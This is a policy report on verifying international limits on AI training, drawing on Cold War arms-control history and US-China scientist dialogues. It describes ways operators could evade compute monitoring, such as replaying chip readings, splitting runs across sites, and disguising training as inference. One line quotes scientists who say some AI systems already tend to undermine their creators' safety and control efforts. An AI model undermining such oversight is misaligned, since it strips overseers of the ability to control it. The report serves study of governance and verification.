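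**Devices and software on the chip.** Chips already report their own power use and temperature, and one study that Gargiulo and Kulp discuss used those readings to identify workloads with an average accuracy of 98 percent. The method caught only 43 percent of the best-disguised training, however, and the operator's software controls the readings, so an operator could cheat by replaying old ones. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software for a protected area of the chip that would give a yes-or-no answer on whether the chip is training a model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The answer would reveal very little, but each side would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with, a problem that meters outside the chip avoid.

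The British company Amodo Design checks declarations by rerunning parts of the declared workload and comparing the outputs. If an operator claimed to be serving an approved model while training a new one, the outputs would not match. This method can catch a false declaration but cannot detect an undeclared data centre. It also requires access to the model and some of its data, so both governments would want a sealed facility that neither could copy from.

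Inspectors can count chips, check seals and see whether machines are off. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often be used in place of technology that does not exist yet. But inspections reveal more than other ways of checking compliance. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on arms control, Daley warned that monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

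Remote sensors would reduce that exposure but not eliminate it. Researchers have used chips' physical emissions to recover a model's design and to reconstruct users' text. IFP describes an alternative in which a trusted AI system would read the sensitive records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both governments would first have to agree on an AI system they trusted, which seems at least as hard as agreeing on an inspector.

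### How a fixed limit ages

A limit on computing would protect less each year, even with perfect monitoring. MIRI assumes that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that assumption, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do after one year what took 3 × 10²⁴ when the limit began. After two years it would match 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice the size of the run for DeepSeek-R1. A developer could legally equal R1 after about 15 months.

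To stay as effective, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The 16-chip threshold for registration would have to fall too, to about five chips and then two. Inspectors would then be looking for a single desktop workstation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the trend would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible.

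The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that had previously needed between 3 × 10²⁴ and 28 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They measured how well models predict text, so their figure leaves out gains from later stages of training.

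Evidence on whether progress has since sped up is mixed. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration. In November the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly seven months in the figure IFP had cited. That trend reflects bigger training runs as well as better methods, so it cannot replace the factor of three, but it gives no reason to expect slower progress.

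If MIRI's ban on research succeeded completely, the limit would stay as strict as it was at the start. If the ban halved the rate of progress, so that the gain took two years instead of one, the limit would still permit three times as much after two years as it did at the start.

Developers can also weaken a limit on large runs by splitting the work across sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would be hard to pick out by satellite, and together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours if they worked at perfect efficiency. Even if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their computing capacity, they would need only 12 days. Daley noted that a run spread over several companies or countries also creates an accounting problem, since each participant could stay under the limit while the total exceeded it.

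Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. MIRI's lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, is meant to cover this, but 100 H100s could reach it in 12 days. Existing detectors are least reliable for light training of this kind. Reinforcement learning may be even harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

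### Checking on research

A researcher may need only a notebook and a few chips to develop a better training method. MIRI's proposed search for unapproved methods in permitted training runs would detect a team that used such a method in a declared run, but not one that saved it to use after the agreement collapsed.

MIRI's proposed interviews with researchers would also be intrusive, because each government would have to let foreigners question its best scientists. It could reasonably fear that some interviewers would try to recruit the scientists as spies. Researchers would have reason to fear their own government if an interview went badly.

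IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' AI research by 2028. A secret program might then need far fewer scientists, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. It would need more chips for its AI researchers, but those chips would be running inference, which the power meters are designed to classify as harmless. A ban on research would then need rules for what AI systems may work on, and inspectors who could read those systems' records.

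### What optimists and sceptics disagree about

Optimists believe that several imperfect checks can be reliable in combination. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine layers of verification so that each covers the others' weak points. If satellites, informers and chip records each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, at least one would expose it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But their failures may not be independent, because a small site with few staff is hard for all of them to find.

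In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also describe approaches to verification that they think can work, though they expect severe political trouble over detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and either the American or the Chinese government could eventually halt the chips remotely. It compares the burden to existing American rules for addictive medicines. The comparison addresses the worry about paperwork better than the worry about security, because the medicine rules don't give a foreign rival the power to shut down American pharmacies.

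Sceptics say the tools for checking compliance are not ready. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi towards a halt, but says that "we do not have the verification technology" to confirm that China had stopped. The US government also considers the tools too immature for a treaty, according to Free Times. IFP, which wants to develop them, says that barely 50 people in the world work on them, and that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or closed data centres.

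Daley's doubt would remain even if the tools improved. Better analysis makes it easier to catch a violation, but it also lets the inspecting side learn more from the same data, including old data it has stored. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt and spying it would accept. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

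On present evidence, the sceptics are right to doubt that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be checked, because small hidden sites could break it and it would need frequent tightening. The optimists have a good case that much higher limits on declared data centres could be checked, because a breach would take a huge site and the early detectors look promising. Neither side has tested a detector against a government that was trying to evade it.

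### A trial between the two governments

IFP proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. The United States and China could adapt it to test the claims they disagree on. Both countries can legally use the H200, the chip in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, so neither would have to reveal its best hardware.

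1. Each government would run a cluster of about 1,000 H200s in a third country and let the other attach meters to the building and to a sample of chips. The host team would declare only inference, but secretly train models at times that a neutral referee had recorded in advance. The disguises would include LoRA, reinforcement learning and runs split between two buildings.
2. The monitoring team would report every run it suspected. If it caught all of 30 secret runs, the true rate of misses would probably be below 10 percent (0.9³⁰ is about 4 percent). To confirm a false alarm rate near 0.1 percent a day, it would need about 3,000 clean days of data, or 30 ordinary data centres watched for 100 days.
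3. A separate team would try to extract secrets from the data the meters had collected, such as the size of the models or the text of users' requests. Each government could then judge what monitoring would cost its own laboratories.
4. Analysts from both countries would search the same commercial satellite images for data centres of 1 to 10 megawatts in countries that had agreed to take part. Neither government would have to show what its spy satellites can do.

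If the monitors caught nearly every run and the data revealed little sensitive information, Sacks could no longer say that nobody could check a limit at declared sites. If one cheap disguise kept working, an agreement on training would have to rely on on-site inspectors or on switching chips off. The satellite search would show how small a hidden site can be before analysts can no longer tell it from a hospital or hotel, and so how low negotiators could set a limit before compliance depended mainly on trust. It could not show how well a determined state would hide a site, because the participating countries would have no reason to try.

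## What past arms talks show about who goes first

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear and chemical weapons for most of the Cold War, and each wanted limits on a rival whose promises it did not trust. Some talks began with two governments, others with three, and others with committees. Five of these talks are relevant to choosing which governments should start talks on AI.

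| Agreement | First negotiators | Time taken | What they agreed | Who joined later | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A 12-member UN commission | Six months | Nothing that took effect | Nobody | The Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Eight years, ending in a ten-day round | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | More than 100 countries | France and China |
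| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union, inside an 18-nation committee | Three years from the first draft | No spread of nuclear weapons; inspections in countries without them | Nearly every country, including France and China in 1992 | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left |
| START I, 1991 | United States and Soviet Union | Nine years, with a 16-month break | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, after the Soviet collapse | Britain, France and China were never asked to join |
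| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A conference of about 40 countries, with US-Soviet talks alongside | 12 to 20 years | Destruction of all chemical weapons, with inspections | 193 members in all | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan |

Estimates of how long the chemical weapons talks took differ because they start from different years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives 12 years, which fits a start in 1980, when the conference set up a working group. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, counts from 1972 and gets about 20 years.

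### An allied majority without the Soviet Union

The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for democracies settling their position first. In November 1945 American, British and Canadian officials agreed on how to seek international control of atomic energy. A month later, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union accepted their idea of a UN commission on the condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

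Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946. Based on the American Acheson-Lilienthal report, it would have given an international authority ownership of the materials and plants needed for bombs. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were adequate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning the weapons first and then discussing how to verify the ban.

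Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), a reporter at the session, dated the vote to 30 December, while the Department of Energy gives 31 December. The majority made no difference because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A different starting group would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in August 1945 he ordered a crash program to build the bomb. Decades later, Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The papers also show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, after one of his scientific advisers warned that the Soviet side seemed to oppose all verification. He supported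 inspection in public while his scientists worked on the bomb, so a friendly speech about human control of AI is weak evidence of what either government would accept.

The 1946 dispute over the order of steps resembles the current one between Washington and Beijing. China objects to safety limits while the United States restricts its access to chips, much as the Soviet Union objected to inspections while the United States kept the only atomic bombs. But China would give up less by accepting limits than Stalin would have by accepting inspections, because China already has advanced AI and trails the United States by months, while the Soviet Union had no bomb.

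The Non-Proliferation Treaty talks also show the risk of settling matters among allies first. When the United States proposed a draft in 1965, it was also discussing a shared nuclear force with its NATO partners. The Soviet Union said this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons and refused to conclude a treaty while the plan stood. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, an official history, calls the dispute the main obstacle for three years. Washington let the plan lapse and reached an understanding with Moscow before consulting its allies at length. The allies kept joint nuclear planning and American weapons on their territory, and the Soviet Union did not challenge either. A coalition that shared chips and military AI, as Dario Amodei has proposed, could similarly obstruct an agreement with China.

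### How fast small groups finish

The Partial Test Ban Treaty looks like strong evidence for starting small. American, British and Soviet delegates met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, finished the text in ten days and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

The same three governments had already failed to agree on a test ban. Talks began in 1955 in a five-country UN subcommittee. After a conference of scientists worked out how to detect tests, the three nuclear powers negotiated in Geneva from October 1958 to January 1962 without reaching a treaty. They disagreed about the number of inspections and whether a government could veto one. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* credits the long discussions with narrowing the differences before the Moscow talks.

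The Cuban missile crisis of autumn 1962 had frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors, though he had rejected the same offer a year earlier. The talks took only ten days, more because of this narrower scope than because fewer countries took part.

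The test ban talks also led to an unverified pause in testing. All three governments stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might force it to resume. France did not test again that summer, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The pause had lasted almost three years, longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect a US-China AI agreement to gain if nobody else joins. But each side could blame an outsider for ending the pause, and neither had to give notice first.

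The START I talks show that two governments can be slow to reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the talks in Geneva on 29 June 1982, as they had announced in a joint statement (Reagan Library, 1982). Soviet negotiators broke them off in November 1983, when the United States began deploying medium-range missiles in Europe. The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, according to the *Preface* to the U.S. Department of State's published records. The presidents signed the treaty on 31 July 1991.

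Much of the delay arose because START I cut existing arsenals and needed rules for counting them. Soviet bombers carried between six and 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and the treaty counted each of the first 180 bombers as eight warheads, according to NTI's *START I*. An AI treaty that limited training would need similar compromises over how to count older chips, less precise arithmetic and work split between sites.

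Unrelated disputes also delayed talks among small groups of governments. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, two weeks before a Paris summit at which the leaders might have settled the test ban. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the US Senate adjourned without voting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US-China AI dialogue, led by the two governments' trade negotiators, faces the same risk.

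### Studies of many agreements

Studies with larger samples support the advantage of small groups, with some reservations. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Richer and more open economies finished sooner. Talks between the United States and China would involve only two countries, but they come from different regions, and China's market is less open than America's.

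In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) used 168 agreements to test several possible causes of delay, including the number of parties and the involvement of outside organisations. She found that the length of talks was related to whether a body other than a government made the first proposal. This matters for AI because research groups and companies have written the most detailed drafts so far.

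Both samples include only agreements, so they offer little evidence about talks that collapsed. The studies understate the drawbacks of large groups if such groups fail more often, and overstate them if governments choose small groups for easy subjects. Trade talks also differ from arms talks because a country can often check a rival's tariffs by asking its own exporters.

### What outsiders wanted

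The Non-Proliferation Treaty came closest to the "few draft, many join" method. The American and Soviet co-chairs of the 18-nation committee began private talks in autumn 1966 and agreed on the central bans by the end of the year. Their governments submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. The other members then demanded changes, and the two powers were on their seventh version by May 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons obtained several things in return for giving them up:

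- access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes;
- a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament;
- the right to arrange inspections as a group, which mattered to five West European countries with a joint system of their own;
- an American offer to admit international inspectors to its own civilian nuclear sites, since countries feared that inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage;
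- a UN Security Council resolution on helping any member threatened with nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. It now has 191 members, according to the United Nations. Nearly 30 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons and nine are known to have them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The treaty is only part of the reason the others don't have them, because many also had American or Soviet protection.

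The benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked best on governments that were willing to go without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted them and never joined. France and China joined only in 1992, when they already had arsenals that the treaty recognised. Cheap AI chips would probably do as little to persuade France to join an AI framework, because it has its own AI developer.

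The promises also led to complaints at the treaty's 1985 review conference, where members expressed great disappointment that the nuclear powers had done so little to disarm. An AI agreement that traded restraint for shared technology would face similar reviews, and a founding member that withheld the technology would give other members a reason to leave.

Any country could join the test ban, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports 116 signatories. But the three founders had more power than other members because each could veto amendments. When enough members forced a conference in 1991 on extending the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the change.

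China had a stronger objection. Burr and Montford show from declassified papers that one of President Kennedy's main aims was to slow China's nuclear program, and his envoy thought that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing. China understood this, refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964, 14 months after the signing. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. A US-China agreement on AI could look similar to India or France if its main effect were to stop them from catching up.

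The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for negotiating in a wide group, but it also depended on the two strongest powers. The United States submitted a draft to the conference in Geneva in 1984. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but it became the basis for the talks, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. Progress came after Moscow agreed in 1987 to inspections without a right of refusal. In September 1989 the two powers agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and test ways to verify it, the Russian think tank PIR Center reported. They signed an accord on 1 June 1990 to stop production and destroy stocks.

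The conference finished 27 months after that accord, and smaller countries helped to close it. Australia offered a compromise text in March 1992, and the German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, drafted wording for the remaining disputes. About 130 states signed within two days in January 1993, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, which came in April 1997. Members also restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The OPCW, the agency that carries out the convention, counts 193 members. Four countries have not joined. Israel signed without ratifying and the other three never signed, according to the Arms Control Association. Membership has not guaranteed compliance. Walker points to two members, Syria, which has repeatedly used chemical weapons, and Russia,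 which has tried to kill opponents with nerve agents.

### Equal forces and open doors

The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable arsenals when they agreed to cut them. START I set the same ceilings for both, and each could give up thousands of warheads and still destroy the other. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compared the two countries' long record of arms talks with a 19th-century naval race between Britain and France, in which neither side sought limits. It examined three factors, including whether the rivals checked if their forces were equivalent. Two cases can suggest why one race led to talks and the other didn't, but they are too few to establish the cause.

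START I was hard to extend to more countries because it was symmetrical. Its rights and duties were written for two parties, so when the Soviet Union broke up, four new states had to divide its inspections, costs and schedules, according to the PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024). The treaty took effect more than three years after it was signed. Adding France or India to a US-China limit on AI training would raise similar questions about whose share of computing power should shrink.

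Equality also affects how much a government is willing to show. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state being watched. Khrushchev, for example, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". By the time of START I, both sides could accept more openness. In the treaty's first seven years, American inspectors made 335 visits and Russian inspectors 243.

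American and Chinese models are only months apart, but American companies have far more computing power. China might therefore fear that inspectors would reveal how weak its chips are, and American laboratories might fear that inspectors would reveal the methods behind their lead. The two governments also have no agreed unit for measuring whether they are equal, as they would if they were counting warheads.

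### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A government that signed a nuclear treaty promised to restrain its own forces, but private companies build AI. To keep an AI agreement, the United States would have to bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have investors and can challenge rules in court. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares meetings of AI scientists with the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, but notes that billions of dollars of corporate money now drive development.

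Chemical weapons are a closer match, because ordinary companies make many of the ingredients. In February 1989 American officials held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to see whether inspectors could work without disrupting the business. The Soviet Union and others then ran trials in their own industries. Governments could run similar trials at AI laboratories before agreeing on any limits.

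**Most uses of AI are civilian.** Governments want to end a costly military competition without losing the technology's valuable civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this conflict as a general problem for arms control. The test ban avoided it by forbidding peaceful nuclear explosions too, because nobody could tell them from weapons tests without further controls. Few people needed peaceful explosions, so banning them did much less harm than a ban on all large training runs would do to hospitals, software companies and scientists.

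Nuclear inspectors can also account for uranium and plutonium, which are physical materials. Governments had founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so an agency was ready to do this work. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI has no such body, so a treaty would have to create one.

AI changes within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 20 months after it was signed. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of software task that AI can complete would grow almost fiftyfold in that time. START I's numerical limits soon became outdated, though NTI judges that its data exchanges and inspections stayed useful to the end.

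The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including undiscovered ones, and uses lists of known chemicals only to decide what to inspect. An AI treaty could likewise ban developing AI for certain purposes, such as helping people build biological weapons, and use a compute threshold only to choose which developers to inspect. Inspectors could lower the threshold without renegotiating the ban. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to write this way, because developers disagree about which systems would lead to it.

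Unlike a nuclear test in the open air, an AI training run leaves no debris for other countries to detect. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that other countries would record a nuclear explosion anywhere. He was largely right about open-air tests but overstated how easily small underground tests could be detected. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only places where both sides thought they could already detect cheating.

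The closest AI equivalent of the 1963 test ban would be a limit on the largest training runs, which need sites too big to hide easily. Negotiators who copied the ban would start there and leave smaller runs for later. They would also have to expect something like what followed the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, made them routine and went on developing new weapons. A treaty banning underground tests as well, finished in 1996, has still not taken effect.

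## Talks between scientists

Before diplomats began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to settle the technical questions. Scientists and former officials from the United States and China now hold unofficial meetings about AI, hoping their discussions will help diplomats.

### What unofficial talks can do

China suspended military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the Americans used unofficial meetings to suggest at what level the talks might resume and what they might cover. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, and her team negotiated the details through formal channels. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the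 talks.

Officials can use such meetings because they can disown the results. R. David Edelman of MIT, who used to work in government, has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security run by Brookings and Tsinghua University. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said that governments have "total deniability" about the results, and that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every point.

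Unofficial groups can also spend years on definitions. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalled that in 2015 the US and Chinese governments promised not to steal trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, though neither trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel expects similar trouble with AI. When Xi calls for "controllable" AI, he may mean that it should be safe for its users or that China should not depend on foreign technology.

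Brookings and Tsinghua University's security institute, CISS, have each written a glossary of AI terms in a parallel project. They published the first terms on 30 August 2024, nine more in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, said the aim was to understand "why we define things differently", China Daily reported. Negotiators could use the glossaries to see which terms they will disagree about, but would still have to resolve those disagreements themselves.

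### Pugwash

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty of them met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia that gave the conferences their name. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. They won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

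During the test ban talks, an idea from a Pugwash meeting became an official proposal. At the meeting, held in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested that sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", could replace some inspections. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The offer did not lead to a complete ban, because the two governments still disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

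It is harder to credit Pugwash with whole treaties. Jerome Wiesner went to the 1960 conference in Moscow and became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. He could take ideas directly to the White House, but he might have reached the same views without going to Moscow. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could travel, so their presence was a sign that it was willing to listen.

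### The Geneva experts of 1958

Governments chose the delegates to the 1958 Conference of Experts and asked them for a report, so it was closer to official talks than Pugwash was. Eisenhower refused to negotiate a test ban until scientists had agreed on how to monitor one. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, but gave way in May. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Moscow thought a treaty would automatically follow the conference, while Washington thought the experts were finding out whether one was possible.

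Delegations from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met from 1 July to 21 August. They soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were harder to identify because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes, and each of the three nuclear powers had a different plan for telling the two apart.

| Plan | Monitoring posts | What it was expected to identify |
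|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110, plus existing earthquake stations | Enough to police a ban, in the Soviet view |
| American | About 650 | 90 percent of events equal to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus ten ships | 90 percent of events equal to 5 kilotons or more |

The experts recommended a system based on the British plan and called it "workable and effective". They did not settle whether a government could veto an inspection of a suspicious event. The next day, Eisenhower proposed political talks, which opened on 31 October.

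The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States finished a new series of tests, and the seven conducted underground suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. On 22 January 1959 the British prime minister told Parliament that the findings cast doubt on the agreed system (Hansard, 1959). Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the findings.

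When the scientists met again in November 1959, they drew different lines through the same measurements. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives both formulas, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion, the formulas give almost the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and far more earthquakes exceed 3.65 than 4.2. The Americans estimated that inspectors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The 1958 experts had assumed 10,000.

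The Soviet team got its formula partly by leaving out data from smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes, which the Americans called a distortion. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. But the Americans' arguments did not simply follow their policy preferences, since Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both argued that a country could muffle a test up to 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. Barth also found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own case.

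Later experience favoured the optimists. Richards and Zavales concluded that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If governments had built the network the experts recommended, it would have performed about ten times better than that. By then governments had settled for a ban that allowed underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

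Scientists who advise on detecting hidden AI training have little data today, and new results will almost certainly change their estimates. A joint technical report on AI would therefore last longer if both governments agreed beforehand on what kind of evidence would justify reopening it and how to analyse that evidence.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua founded it in 2023. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from AI laboratories. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, covers the first four, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the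 fifth in full.

| Meeting | Date | Key words | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 31 October 2023 | "Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" | An international process for coordinating on advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | No system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Red lines, including bans on AI that deceives its creators or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
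| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | "recognize AI safety as a global public good" | An international body, proof of safety from developers, and research funds |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Some systems already show a "propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts" | Mandatory safety tests and red lines that others can verify |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | "recognise the common threat" of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Legal thresholds for testing models and delaying their release |

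The Venice signatories gave the most detail about institutions. Under their proposal, developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. Warning thresholds would be set below those lines, and once a model passed one, a government could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before training continued. Independent research funds would grow until they equalled a third of all spending on AI research and development.

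In London the scientists discussed the misuse of AI. They expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, and to put these levels into law. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair weaknesses before the wider release. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

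The subjects discussed in London are closer to what the two governments already discuss. Four weeks later, Bessent said his main reason for wanting talks with China was misuse by non-state actors. The scientists may have influenced him, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos that spring, and officials and scientists were both reacting to that news.

IDAIS participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but the account does not name the officials or any policy that changed afterwards.

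### Assessments of the science

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned scientists to summarise what is known about AI risks in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts controlled the text, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Russell, Yao and Zhang also contributed, so all four founders of IDAIS worked on the report.

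*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) praised the interim report but listed several limitations. The interim report covered only general-purpose AI and only its risks, and Ireland's representative dissented, finding its tone "excessively negative". Its writers relied on published sources and could not use companies' private data. The paper recommended two separate processes, a slow one at the UN with close government involvement and a fast annual one run by independent scientists. Even an annual report would quickly become outdated at the pace of progress METR has measured.

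Governments have not always acted on the findings. In May 2024, the United States and several allies said in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, published by the UK government, that they intended to use assessments like this one to guide their policies. Nine months later, the evidence had not weakened, but the United States had a new administration. Just after the first full edition came out, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cited a newspaper report that Washington had insisted on a summit statement that did not mention existential risk.

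### Meetings between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026). Participants met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Kimmel reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

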